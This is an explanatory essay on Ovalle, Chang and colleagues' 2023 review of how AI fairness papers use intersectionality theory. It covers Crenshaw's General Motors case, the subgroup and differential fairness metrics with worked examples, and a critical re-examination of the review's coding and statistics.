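# Kai-Wei Chang and the Critical Review of Intersectionality in AI Fairness

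## Intersectionality as a social theory and as a fairness metric

Intersectionality is a framework from Black feminist thought and legal scholarship for studying how systems such as racism and sexism work together, and for opposing them. Researchers in AI fairness, who study whether machine-learning models treat some groups of people worse than others, have borrowed the term. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) read 30 papers from that field and concluded that most of them reduce the framework to making a model's results similar across subgroups such as Black women. They do not reject that goal, but they argue that it leaves out the social arrangements that produce inequality, which the framework exists to examine.

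The review presents the shared claims of five authors. Anaelia Ovalle, Arjun Subramonian and Kai-Wei Chang worked in the computer science department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) when they presented it at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, in August 2023. Vagrant Gautam was at Saarland University in Germany. Gilbert Gee, from UCLA's community health department, is the only social scientist among them. Chang researches natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He is listed last, where computer scientists usually put the senior researcher.

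In 2016, Chang, Tolga Bolukbasi and three others showed that word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, computed from the words that appear near them) picked up gender stereotypes from the news articles they were trained on. They proposed a way to subtract the gender component from the embeddings of words like "programmer". With Jieyu Zhao and others, Chang then studied image-labelling models that exaggerate the gender patterns in their training data, and programs that match "he" or "she" to an occupation more accurately when the match fits the stereotype. These studies, all from before 2023, compared men with women and did not examine gender in combination with race.

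### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). (Ovalle and colleagues date the article to 1981 in their text, but their reference list has the right year.) She criticized the habit, among judges as well as activists, of treating race and sex as separate axes and examining one at a time, and her first example was a lawsuit.

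Five Black women sued General Motors and the car workers' union over layoffs at the company's St. Louis assembly plant. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit described the plant's hiring history in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970 the company kept women off the assembly line, citing state laws that limited their working day to nine hours. It employed some women in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant had one Black woman on its payroll, a janitor. It hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off about a quarter of its 8,561 workers. Its agreement with the union required it to lay off the newest workers first, and the layoffs reached those who had started after May 24, 1968, including every Black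 woman in production.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the Black women suing General Motors. The company had hired women, all of them white, for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose Title VII bans employment discrimination, so the court saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to carry forward. It recommended that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim by joining another suit against the company, but they answered that their claim was not purely about race. The court refused outright to recognize "black women" as a separate class. In the passage that Crenshaw quotes, it said that doing so would invite new protected groups "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

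Retellings of the case often omit the appeal. The appeal judges wrote that they did not entirely subscribe to the trial court's reasoning. They upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims on other grounds, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that an otherwise neutral seniority system stays lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act, and they revived the race claim. Crenshaw also noted that other courts had held that Title VII does protect Black women. The trial court's refusal was therefore never settled law nationally, and her argument doesn't require it to be. She argued that the ordinary picture of sex discrimination is based on white women's experience and that of race discrimination on Black men's, so a Black woman is protected only as far as her case resembles one of theirs. In a footnote, she pointed out that white men who sue for reverse discrimination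 also combine race and sex, since the employer has disfavoured neither white women nor Black men, yet she found no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the court made the opposite mistake. Moore alleged that the company passed over women and Black workers for promotion. Because she had complained as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent women in general, so she could not use the company-wide figures. She could use only statistics on Black women, a group so small that two promotions would have closed the gap.

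Crenshaw anticipated the objection that she was contradicting herself, since she seemed to be saying that courts harm Black women both by treating them the same as everyone else and by treating them as different. She replied with the analogy that gave the theory its name, comparing discrimination to traffic through an intersection. A person standing there may be hit by a car from either street or by several cars at once, and the skid marks don't always show which driver was responsible. In her account, Black women sometimes suffer the discrimination that white women face, sometimes the discrimination that Black men face, and often both together. Sometimes they also suffer discrimination aimed at Black women in particular, which one could not predict by adding racism and sexism together.

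Another image in the same article is less famous but more directly relevant to AI fairness. Crenshaw describes a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with the most disadvantaged at the bottom and those with just one disadvantage at the top, their heads against the ceiling. The people upstairs open a hatch for anyone who can say that "but for" the ceiling she would be up there too, and only the top layer can climb through. Crenshaw objects that antidiscrimination law corrects isolated interferences with a process it otherwise treats as fair. She argues that it should start with the people at the bottom and focus on what would improve their condition. Her evidence is a close reading of a few court opinions, and she acknowledges that she cannot know the circumstances behind them. This evidence supports a claim about how legal categories work, but it provides no estimate of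 how often Black women face each kind of discrimination.

Crenshaw (1991), in *Mapping the Margins*, extended the idea from employment to violence against women of color and divided it into three parts. Structural intersectionality concerns the circumstances people live in; political intersectionality concerns how feminist and antiracist campaigns, each with its own agenda, can both push an issue aside; and representational intersectionality concerns images of women of color in popular culture. For the structural part, she made a brief field study of shelters for battered women in minority communities in Los Angeles. Many of the women there were poor and unemployed. A shelter that dealt only with the violence would have failed them, because discrimination in hiring and housing made it harder to leave a violent partner, and high unemployment in their communities left friends and relatives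 less able to offer them a place to stay. Crenshaw added that she was not offering a complete theory of identity, and that class, sexual orientation and age also belonged in the analysis.

### Collins and the matrix of domination

The review takes its title from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. Collins (1990), in *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination*, wrote about the role of knowledge in empowering oppressed people. Collins (2017), in *The Difference That Power Makes*, later defined the matrix of domination as the way intersecting systems of oppression organise political domination across a whole society. Each society has its own matrix. The United States and Brazil both have histories of slavery and colonial rule, but racism, sexism and class exploitation fit together differently in the two countries, and neither pattern can be inferred from the other or from a general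 law.

Collins sorts power into four domains to study a particular matrix. Roughly, the structural domain covers large institutions such as labour markets and courts; the disciplinary domain, the rules and surveillance through which organisations manage people; the cultural domain, the ideas that make an inequality look natural; and the interpersonal domain, everyday dealings between individuals. She assumes no causal order among them. The General Motors case involves at least two, since a state law on working hours combined with a company's layoff rule.

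Collins and Crenshaw both connect study with praxis, meaning practical action for social justice that draws on critical study. Crenshaw's reason is close to a lawyer's ordinary concern, since how a court describes a wrong determines who gets a remedy. Collins gives two further reasons. The first is that institutions that exclude people from government and research also lose what those people know about the problems they live with, so the problems go unsolved. The second is that people at the bottom of several hierarchies are better placed than others to see how the hierarchies support one another. This last claim is the most open to dispute, because a good vantage point does not guarantee a correct explanation, and Collins treats it as a premise without testing it. But it is hard to deny the weaker claim that investigators will miss things if they never hear from the people affected, and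 that claim is enough to support most of the programme.

Collins also warned that fellow scholars constantly mentioned power while replacing "racism" with "race" and "sexism" with "sex", and that merely mentioning power may do more harm than good. The same replacement occurs when a dataset has columns headed "race" and "sex". Ovalle and colleagues applied this concern to computer science, using a book by Collins and Sirma Bilge to derive six tenets for judging papers.

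### What fairness researchers measure

Fairness metrics start from the kind of evidence the General Motors plaintiffs relied on, a table of outcomes by group. Group fairness requires a model's results to be similar across the groups defined by one protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race or sex on which discrimination is prohibited or of concern. A common version, statistical parity, compares the share of each group that receives the good outcome, such as a loan. Other versions compare error rates.

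Checking one attribute at a time can miss a great deal. Suppose a lender's applicants divide evenly into Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the lender approves all the Black men, all the white women and nobody else. Half of the men get loans and so do half of the women. Half of the Black applicants get loans and so do half of the white ones. Both checks come out perfect, and every Black woman goes home without a loan. Michael Kearns and colleagues gave this pattern the name "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Their remedy was subgroup fairness, which extends the comparison to groups defined by combinations of attributes. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, restate the rule for a yes-or-no decision *M(x)* and a group *g*:

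$$\left|\,P(M(x)=1)-P(M(x)=1\mid g)\,\right|\times P(g)\;\le\;\gamma$$

The expression multiplies the gap between the whole population's approval rate and the group's by the group's share of the population. The model's score is the largest value over all the groups, and lower is better. For the lender above, Black women have a gap of 0.5 and a share of 0.25, so the score is 0.125. A check by sex or by race alone would have returned zero.

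Foulds and colleagues objected to the multiplication by group size, because it makes unfairness to a small minority count for little. Kearns and colleagues had a statistical reason for it (estimates for small groups are shaky), but for a metric with intersectionality in its name the cost seemed too high. Foulds and colleagues proposed differential fairness instead. They started from the 80% rule, a guideline in US federal regulations under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's counts as evidence of adverse impact. They kept the ratio, dropped the fixed threshold, and applied the comparison to every combination of attributes and every possible outcome. A decision process is ε-differentially fair if, for any outcome *y* and any two combinations of attributes *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ,

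$$e^{-\epsilon}\;\le\;\frac{P(M(x)=y\mid s_i)}{P(M(x)=y\mid s_j)}\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}$$

ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' probabilities of the same outcome. Equal treatment gives ε = 0. At the 80% line, where the smaller probability is 80% of the larger, ε is about 0.223. The imaginary lender has no finite ε because some subgroups have no chance of a loan.

If the metric holds at a given ε for the full combinations of attributes, it also holds at that ε for any smaller set of them, so a process that passes for race, gender and nationality together passes at least as well for gender alone. This is because the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for the subgroups of women, and so must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. An auditor therefore needs to check only the finest subgroups, and that check also catches gerrymandering.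 The permutation and combination that the Missouri court had feared becomes a matter of computing time. With ten two-valued attributes, the auditor checks 1,024 subgroups, compared with 59,048 groups if every broader grouping needed its own check.

### The admissions example

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the metric with applicants to a fictional university, using numbers adapted from a well-known medical dataset on kidney stones.

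| Applicants | Admitted | Admission rate | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1, gender A | 81 of 87 | 0.931 | 6 | 0.069 |
| Race 1, gender B | 234 of 270 | 0.867 | 36 | 0.133 |
| Race 2, gender A | 192 of 263 | 0.730 | 71 | 0.270 |
| Race 2, gender B | 55 of 80 | 0.688 | 25 | 0.313 |

Take gender alone. The university refused 77 of 350 applicants of gender A and 61 of 350 of gender B, a ratio of 1.26, and the logarithm of that is 0.233. For race alone the refusals are 96 of 343 against 42 of 357, which gives a ratio of 2.38 and an ε of 0.867. For the two combined, the highest refusal rate belongs to race 2, gender B, and the lowest to race 1, gender A:

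$$\epsilon=\ln\frac{25/80}{6/87}=\ln 4.53=1.511$$

Refusal rates determine the metric's value because the definition takes the worst case over all outcomes. Applicants from the most favoured subgroup are only 1.35 times as likely to be admitted as those from the least favoured, a ratio whose logarithm is 0.303, but applicants from the least favoured subgroup are four and a half times as likely to be refused.

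Under the 80% rule, which compares admission rates, the university passes by gender (0.94) and by race (0.82) but fails for the extreme subgroups (0.74). The gender check is also misleading, because gender B has the higher admission rate overall but gender A has the higher rate within each race. This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, arises because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates, while most applicants of gender B belong to race 1.

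The choice of metric also affects how much a small subgroup counts. Race 2, gender B has the lowest admission rate of the four subgroups, but under the size-weighted rule of Kearns and colleagues it has the smallest score, about 0.013, because it has only 80 members. Differential fairness makes that subgroup central to its measure, ε. However, ε is somewhat unstable, since six more refusals among the 87 applicants of race 1, gender A would lower it from 1.51 to 0.85.

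Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that ε does not determine whether a disparity comes from discrimination, wider systemic factors or neither. For example, if one group applies mostly to departments that refuse nearly everyone, its overall refusal rate rises even when each department treats all its applicants alike. For such cases, the researchers offer a variant that computes ε within each department and reports the worst value. But someone still has to decide whether the choice of department is an innocent explanation or part of the problem, perhaps because schools steered some pupils away from the less selective subjects. The formula also does not distinguish between a group with a history of power and a group without one, so swapping the group labels in the table would leave ε at 1.511.

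The St. Louis layoffs of January 1974 put about a quarter of the plant out of work, including every Black woman in production. Anyone who computed ε for these layoffs would have found an enormous disparity. The company had applied a single rule, date of hire, to everyone. Black women were last on the list because of whom the plant had hired before 1970, and a table of layoffs doesn't show that history.

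## How the review coded thirty papers and what it counted

Ovalle and colleagues wanted to know how often fairness researchers examine what produces the outcomes they measure. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers, and kept 30 that had appeared in AI venues. They read these with a list of questions based on intersectionality theory and recorded which questions each paper's authors had addressed, even in passing.

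### The search

They stopped at 30 so that they could annotate every paper and have several people annotate some of them. They also wanted to search as a fairness researcher would when looking for earlier work on intersectionality. The search is sensible for that purpose but hard to repeat, because Google Scholar results for the same query can vary by time and place, and the review doesn't include a search date or a list of the 45 excluded papers. The "AI venue" requirement was loose, since the 30 include papers from a database conference, a visualisation conference and the social-science journal *Big Data & Society*.

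The search words matter more, because all 30 papers contain "intersectional" or "intersectionality", and a keyword search can easily miss a paper that studies combined groups under another name. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proposed the subgroup rule that Foulds and colleagues later criticized. It used Black women as an example and cited a Facebook hate-speech policy that protected them as a distinct class, but it is not among the 30. Neither is *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which is about multicalibration, the requirement that a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes within each of a very large number of subgroups. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022), which is in the sample, called these two papers perhaps the best-known works on the problem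 and noted that they "never use the word 'intersectionality'".

Leaving out such papers probably makes the field look better than it is, because researchers who never mention intersectionality have less reason to discuss the theory behind it. Wang and colleagues instead searched nine conferences for papers on fairness and bias, kept the 58 with at least 75 citations, and narrowed those to 26 that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the 26 algorithms could handle anything beyond a two-valued attribute, and only seven of those papers had results for more than one kind of attribute, such as race together with sex. Ovalle and colleagues would have found little to code in most of that sample. Their percentages therefore describe research that invokes intersectionality, which is a small part of AI fairness.

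### Six tenets and twenty questions

The researchers took six tenets from Collins and Bilge and, over more than six months, wrote 20 guiding questions, three or four for each tenet. The table paraphrases one question per tenet and gives the share of papers that met the tenet. The counts are calculated from the review's percentages.

| Tenet | What it concerns | A guiding question | Papers meeting it |
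|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The many interacting parts of a problem, and the tension between studying it and acting on it | Do the authors consider combined social categories? | 29 (97%) |
| Social inequality | How unequal outcomes arise and persist, on the view that they are not natural or inevitable | Do they ground their work in the social or historical setting of an inequality? | 25 (83%) |
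| Social justice | Action against injustice, guided by critical study | Do they name social justice as a commitment or motive? | 25 (83%) |
| Relationality | How social groups and structures of power shape one another | Do they discuss relationships between groups or between structures? | 18 (60%) |
| Social context | The place, history and social position from which people do research | Do they describe their own social position in relation to the work? | 17 (57%) |
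| Social power | How intersecting power relations produce social divisions and unequal results | Do they mention power? | 16 (53%) |

Relationality is the most abstract of the six. Collins and Bilge divide it into addition (what an analysis misses when it leaves out intersections), articulation (how relationships strengthen or dissolve those intersections) and co-formation (how categories such as race and gender take shape together). Ovalle and colleagues give a more concrete example for AI, in which an auditing framework built on European assumptions can fail to detect inequalities when companies deploy a system worldwide. They locate power in human choices about a system's design, data and deployment, and about the definition of fairness it has to satisfy. In their account, complexity covers more than the number of subgroups and includes designing a system with people whom AI has harmed,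 instead of guessing at their needs.

A paper met a tenet if an annotator found an answer, even an implicit one, to at least one of its questions. High scores therefore mean little. The search terms alone nearly guaranteed the 97% for complexity, since almost any paper about subgroups considers combined social categories. The low scores are more informative. All 30 papers use a term from a theory about power, but in 14 of them the annotators found no answer to any of the four questions on power, including whether the authors mention it at all.

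Other readers could derive a different list from the same theory. Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) did so in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, where they read 23 papers and judged three in depth against five guidelines. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that their training and experience influenced how they interpreted the tenets. They also write that the questions are not a checklist for deciding who has "truly" engaged with intersectionality, and that papers are "static snapshots" that leave out much of a research project.

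That second caveat applies especially to social context. All three of its questions concern what authors disclose about their own position and its limits, which computer scientists do not usually include in papers. The annotators judged that Youjin Kong, a philosopher whose 2022 paper criticizes the same narrow reading of intersectionality as the review does, also failed to state her social context. A missing statement is much stronger evidence of what the field expects people to write than of whether they thought about their position while doing the work.

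### How far the annotators agreed

Three annotators coded 11 of the 30 papers. To measure their agreement, Ovalle and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no tag, two people answering at random agree half the time, so

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-\tfrac12}{1-\tfrac12}=2P_o-1$$

where *P*ₒ is the share of annotator pairs that agree. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than coin-tossing would give.

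Three annotators make three pairs. On any one tenet they either all agree, which gives three agreeing pairs, or split two to one, which leaves one. Six tenets make 18 pairs in total. If the annotators split on a single tenet, 16 of the 18 pairs agree:

$$\kappa=2\times\frac{16}{18}-1=0.78$$

If the annotators split on two tenets, 14 pairs agree and kappa falls to 0.56. Only these two values and 1 occur in the review. The annotators agreed on every tenet for four papers, split on one tenet for three papers, and split on two tenets for the other four. The average kappa is 0.78, with 11 of 66 decisions split.

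That is respectable, but the measure is lenient here. Nearly every paper considers combined categories, so annotators who know this will agree on complexity far more than half the time without reading closely. If chance agreement is calculated from how often each of the six tenets appears in the sample, the average drops to about 0.68 (own calculation from the review's figures).

The larger gap is that the review has no agreement scores for the remaining 19 papers, and states only that at least one person annotated each. The scores also cover only whether a tenet was present, not how many of its questions a paper answered, which the authors use as a measure of depth.

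### What the totals can support

Sixty percent of the papers answered at least one question about relationality, but only 7%, or two papers, answered at least three. The authors say the drop was largest for complexity and give a figure of 20%. Since relationality dropped by 53 percentage points, 20% is probably the share of papers that answered at least three questions about complexity. Either way, few papers did more than touch on most of the tenets.

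Ovalle and colleagues find it suspect that so many papers profess concern for justice and inequality while so few discuss power. The gap between 25 papers and 16 is wide enough to take seriously. The counts for the bottom three tenets, relationality (18), context (17) and power (16), are too close to rank reliably, given that the annotators disagreed on one decision in six. Even if the 30 papers were a random sample, the 53% for power would be compatible with a true share of about 36% to 70% (own calculation).

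Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021) conducted a much larger review, *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, which searched several databases and found 707 articles, most of them from psychology, sociology and medicine. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, and the team published its search terms. Of the 681 articles that analysed data, 68.0% cited at least one of three foundational sources: Crenshaw, Collins, and the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group that in the 1970s described systems of oppression as interlocking. In the AI sample, 22 of 30 papers (73%) cited intersectionality scholarship, which was defined more broadly. These AI researchers therefore don't seem to cite the theory less often than other quantitative researchers who invoke it. Bauer and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the articles never defined intersectionality, so loose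 use of the term is not limited to computer science.

### Papers that cite the theory and papers that do not

At first, Ovalle and colleagues counted a paper as citing intersectionality theory only if it cited one of four works, including Crenshaw's 1989 article and the book by Collins and Bilge. During the coding, they noticed that many papers cited other scholarship on the subject, so they broadened the definition to include any work from outside computer science that treats intersectionality as a framework for critical study and action.

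Of the 22 papers that cite such work, 64% met the power tenet, compared with 25% of the eight that do not. The shares for inequality were 91% and 62%. More than 80% of the papers in each group met the complexity tenet, and the same was true of justice. The authors attribute this to computer scientists' tendency to understand intersectionality as a rejection of single categories, and to the general ethos of fairness research.

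Power appears in 14 of the 22 papers that cite Crenshaw and 2 of the 8 that don't. The review reports no significance test. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of about 0.10 (own calculation), which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if citation and power were unrelated. The split for inequality, 20 of 22 against 5 of 8, gives almost the same value. Neither difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and if the annotators had found power in one more of the eight papers, p for power would have risen to 0.24. The pattern is still plausible. Reading Crenshaw may lead people to write about power, or people who already care about power may go and read Crenshaw, and the review's data can't separate the two explanations.

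Two statements in the review's later section, which makes seven criticisms based on a closer reading, conflict with these counts. The authors say that 53% of the papers citing the literature mention power, but that is the figure for all 30 papers, and the correct one is 64%. They also say that three papers discuss intersectionality without citing relevant work, although their own table marks all three as citing it. The table is right about at least one, since Foulds and colleagues cite both Crenshaw and Collins. Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, also cite Crenshaw, at least in one version of their paper. The third is a survey of fairness notions by Karima Makhlouf and colleagues. The group without citations has only eight papers, so moving three more into it could change the comparison considerably.

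### Where the authors see bias

Ovalle and colleagues also sorted the papers by how they explain bias. Ten treat it as statistical, meaning a fault in the data or the model. Eleven treat it as systemic, meaning a product of social structures that then enters the technology. Nine give both explanations. In the statistical group, 60% of papers met the criterion for inequality, and 30% met each of the criteria for power, context and relationality. In the systemic group, 100% met the criterion for inequality, 73% met the one for context and 67% met the one for relationality.

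These are some of the widest gaps in the review, but the coding scheme creates part of them. If a paper has a paragraph on how unequal policing produces skewed arrest data, an annotator would tag its source of bias as systemic because of that paragraph, and could also use it to answer yes to a question about inequality. The split is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a systemic view of bias leads researchers to the other tenets.

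The authors conclude that papers with both explanations have the best coverage overall, but by their own figures these papers cover inequality and context less often than the systemic group does. Subtracting the other two groups from the totals leaves eight of the nine papers covering inequality and six covering context.

### Pipeline stages and the engineering papers

The review also tagged papers by the stage of model building they address. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing works with the finished model's outputs. Two further tags cover the whole pipeline and the broader processes of AI design and research. None of the pre-processing papers met the criteria for power, context or relationality. The share that met the criteria for context rose from 25% for in-processing to 50% for post-processing and 71% for papers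 that apply intersectionality across the whole pipeline. The share for power fell from 50% for in-processing to 25% for post-processing.

The groups are so small that the 25% for the four in-processing papers is one paper. The 25% for post-processing can't come from all ten papers with that tag, since a quarter of ten is not a whole number. It does fit the eight papers with only that tag, which suggests that the calculation excluded papers with two tags. The 71% can't come from the five full-pipeline papers either, though five out of seven would produce it.

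In their most striking result, the authors report that "*No* engineering papers" met power, relationality, context or inequality. Eleven papers have the engineering tag, but ten of them also have another tag. The exception is a paper by Zhongjun Jin and colleagues on a system for finding gaps in a dataset's coverage of subgroups. If the authors also left out papers with several tags when they compared types of computer science paper, only this one would remain, which would explain the result.

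The claim cannot be true of all 11 engineering papers, because only five of the 30 papers failed to meet the inequality tenet, so at least six of the 11 met it. All four in-processing papers have the engineering tag, and the review's own figures show that two of them met the power tenet. Foulds and colleagues wrote one of the 11, and before they define their metric they reject the assumption that society is a level playing field. They argue that racism, poverty across generations and mass incarceration often produce the differences in "merit" or "risk" that a model finds between groups, though their formula may make little use of this argument.

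The percentages for theoretical papers, 32% for context and 41% for relationality, have a similar problem. Ten papers have that tag, so neither percentage is possible.

Ovalle and colleagues also looked at whether papers draw on research outside AI and intersectionality scholarship, which they call synergy. They report that no engineering paper does, but their table gives the synergy tag to two papers tagged as engineering, the one by Foulds and colleagues and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial gender classifiers. Among the 11 papers that treat bias as systemic, they attribute a large benefit to synergy, with "63-73% more papers" discussing complexity and justice. Nine of the 11 have the synergy tag and two do not. If all 11 discussed complexity, the difference between nine elevenths and two elevenths would be 64 percentage points. The reported gap may therefore reflect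 only the sizes of the two groups.

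## What the review criticised and what it recommended

Ovalle and colleagues base much of their case on a closer reading of the papers, which leads them to seven criticisms. Each comes with a recommendation for researchers and often also for their "leadership". None of the recommendations is to stop comparing subgroups, which Ovalle and colleagues consider useful as long as it leads to questions about why the groups fare differently. "We do not reject subgroup fairness outright", they write, and they later say the same of statistical approaches to reducing harm in general. They also say they are criticising individual researchers less than the incentives that govern publishing and corporate work.

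### Goals borrowed from metrics, law and benchmarks

Many of the papers use "intersectionality" as another name for subgroup fairness. Mougan and colleagues, for instance, created a variable for "intersectional fairness" by combining a dataset's ethnicity and marital status columns into one called EthnicMarital. The new column lets an auditor compare more groups, but it holds no information about why marital status might matter more for some ethnic groups than for others. The review recommends statistical methods that preserve the social and historical characteristics of each combined group, and cites the paper by Wang and colleagues as a model. A formula can hardly do this alone, so following the recommendation probably requires more reasoning about which groups to compare and what a gap between them means.

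Other papers take their goal from anti-discrimination law. Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau, who estimate unfairness across combined groups from unfairness on single attributes, start from the 10 to 20 attributes on which discrimination is typically prohibited. Ovalle and colleagues criticise this reliance on the law, citing the legal scholar Alan Freeman. He argued in the 1970s that American law treats racial discrimination as acts by wrongdoers, when it is also a condition that people live in. Anyone who has not discriminated on purpose can then feel innocent of that condition. The General Motors case fits his description well, because the company's seniority rule was lawful under Title VII regardless of its hiring history.

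The field's favourite legal rule is the 80% rule, which Foulds and colleagues extended into differential fairness. It is a guideline for identifying unintentional discrimination, so Freeman's point about intent fits it less well. His broader point still applies, because the rule compares selection rates without accounting for the conditions that shaped the pool of applicants. The review advises researchers to read critical legal scholarship and to learn from marginalized communities how systems that pass a legal audit can still harm them.

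Ovalle and colleagues also object when researchers treat a better fairness score as social justice regardless of the task. Their example is *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2020), which used recidivism prediction (estimating whether a defendant will reoffend) as a benchmark. The review quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who calls such prediction a by-product of selective policing and punishment, and concludes that the task "only serves to uphold the carceral state". On that view, nobody should use the tool, even if its scores are equalized across subgroups.

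The evidence does not support the word "only". The review cites two critical works but does not examine how any court uses the scores, and a judge might use a low score to release somebody. Testing a method on a public dataset is also different from deploying it. But the narrower point is sound, because a metric computed from a system's outputs cannot show whether anyone should build the system. The review recommends investing in the knowledge of the communities that AI systems harm and giving priority to reducing that harm.

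### People and structures missing from the papers

Most of the papers that discuss power attribute it to the AI system and leave out the people who made it. Ovalle and colleagues call this technodeterminism. They quote Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, who studied occupational stereotypes in the language model GPT-2 and warned that models can worsen existing biases and harm marginalized communities. Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe, among the few exceptions, ask who gets to pick an algorithm's objective function, the quantity it tries to maximize. Engineers can fix a fault in the model, but if the fault is in the choice of objective, other people may need a say in that choice. The review recommends that researchers state how their methods could perpetuate inequality, write down their design choices at the start of a project, and revise the list as the design changes.

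The relationships between structures also tend to disappear when researchers turn theory into statistics. For example, the Bayesian paper deals with scarce data on a subgroup such as Black women by drawing on patterns in larger groups, such as white women and Black men. Researchers dispute the merits of this practice. Ovalle and colleagues object to statistical estimation only when it comes without a statement of the social assumptions behind it, in this case about how racism and sexism combine. They recommend publishing those assumptions next to the statistical ones and holding "vigilance check-ins" at milestones in a project.

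Many authors also leave out their own context, or mention it only as a limitation. In their paper on fair rankings, Ke Yang, Joshua Loftus and Julia Stoyanovich place the social construction of sensitive attributes outside its scope, though they grant that it matters in any real application. Ovalle and colleagues would like authors to begin with their context and explain how it shaped their choices. They also recommend ongoing discussion of whose knowledge is treated as universal, with time and resources from leadership. They follow their own advice by stating their training and their location in the United States or Europe. They also admit that they supported their critical analysis with empirical evidence to get it published, so the incentives they criticize shaped their own paper.

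The remaining criticism concerns citations. Jian Kang and colleagues cite only Buolamwini and Gebru's study of gender classifiers when they describe intersectionality, but that study measured error rates for combined groups and did not set out the theory. The review connects such omissions to the scholar Nikol Alexander-Floyd's argument that social scientists writing about intersectionality had erased Black women's scholarship. It recommends that authors read and cite work from outside computer science and explain how it informs their methods, and that peer reviewers enforce this. This is the easiest of the seven recommendations to enforce, but also the easiest to satisfy without changing anything else, since an author can just add Crenshaw's 1989 article to the reference list.

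### Kong's argument against parity

In the closest predecessor, *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color* (2022), Kong found three problems with the view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if the probability of an outcome is roughly equal across all subgroups.

One problem is that the view concerns intersecting attributes, such as race and gender, when the theory is mainly about intersecting oppressions, such as racism and sexism. Another is a dilemma over how many attributes to include. Kong explains in *Unfairness in AI* (2022), a summary for the American Philosophical Association's blog, that a standard covering every combination has to keep splitting groups (Black women, then working-class Black women, then queer working-class Black women) until only individuals remain. If the auditor stops earlier, the choice of protected groups is arbitrary, and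 unfairness can go undetected in the groups left out. The last problem is that equal outcomes are only part of fairness, which also has non-distributive aspects that comparing outcome rates cannot capture. Kong therefore distinguishes the weak sense of fairness common in the literature from a strong one that requires more than parity.

The splitting ends once every group has one member, so Kong overstates it by calling it an infinite regress. But groups can become that small after relatively few splits. Foulds and colleagues tested their metric on census records of 32,561 people. Fifteen yes-or-no attributes would define 32,768 subgroups, more than the number of people in the data, and one person is not enough to estimate a subgroup's rate.

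The same case study illustrates the other side of the dilemma. The researchers used only race, gender and nationality, reduced nationality to "U.S." and "other", and merged the Native American category into the racial category "other" because both contained very few people. Merging small categories is ordinary statistical practice, but it left the researchers unable to detect any disparity specific to Native Americans, a group long dispossessed by the state that ran the census.

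Kong's dilemma does not rule out subgroup metrics, however, because the choice of groups need not be arbitrary. An auditor who knows a labour market's history has reasons to examine some groups first. Those reasons have to come from outside the metric, and on this point Kong's argument supports the review's. Ovalle and colleagues credit Kong with identifying the narrow reading and describe their own scope as wider.

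### Tools for recording feminicides

The review repeatedly cites *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* as an example of better practice. For this paper, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) worked with activists who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. Governments often collect poor data on these killings, so activists build their own records, known as counterdata, from news reports. The researchers and activists together designed datasets and machine-learning models to find relevant articles.

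Suresh and colleagues object that most fairness research audits existing systems without questioning the underlying inequalities. They began with a task that the activists were already doing. The activists also helped define what to detect, because groups differ over which deaths count as feminicide. The team collected and labelled articles in rounds, looking for the model's weaknesses and reconsidering whom the definition included. They also built models for particular groups of victims, since a model trained on all cases may mostly learn the patterns of the majority. They evaluated the results with numerical tests and asked the activists to judge whether the results were relevant to them.

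Catherine D'Ignazio, one of the researchers, listed practical aims for such tools in slides for a 2021 meeting on gender statistics. She wanted them to accommodate different definitions of feminicide, fit the activists' existing workflows, and reduce emotional as well as physical labour (D'Ignazio, 2021). Reading reports of killings every day is distressing. A model that removes irrelevant articles could spare people some of this distress, but measuring its accuracy would not establish whether it did.

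The project addresses several of the criticisms. The people closest to the harm helped choose the objective, and the researchers openly described their feminist approach and their process. It still needs comparisons between subgroups, because a tool that misses reports about Black or Indigenous women would repeat the neglect that the activists are trying to correct.

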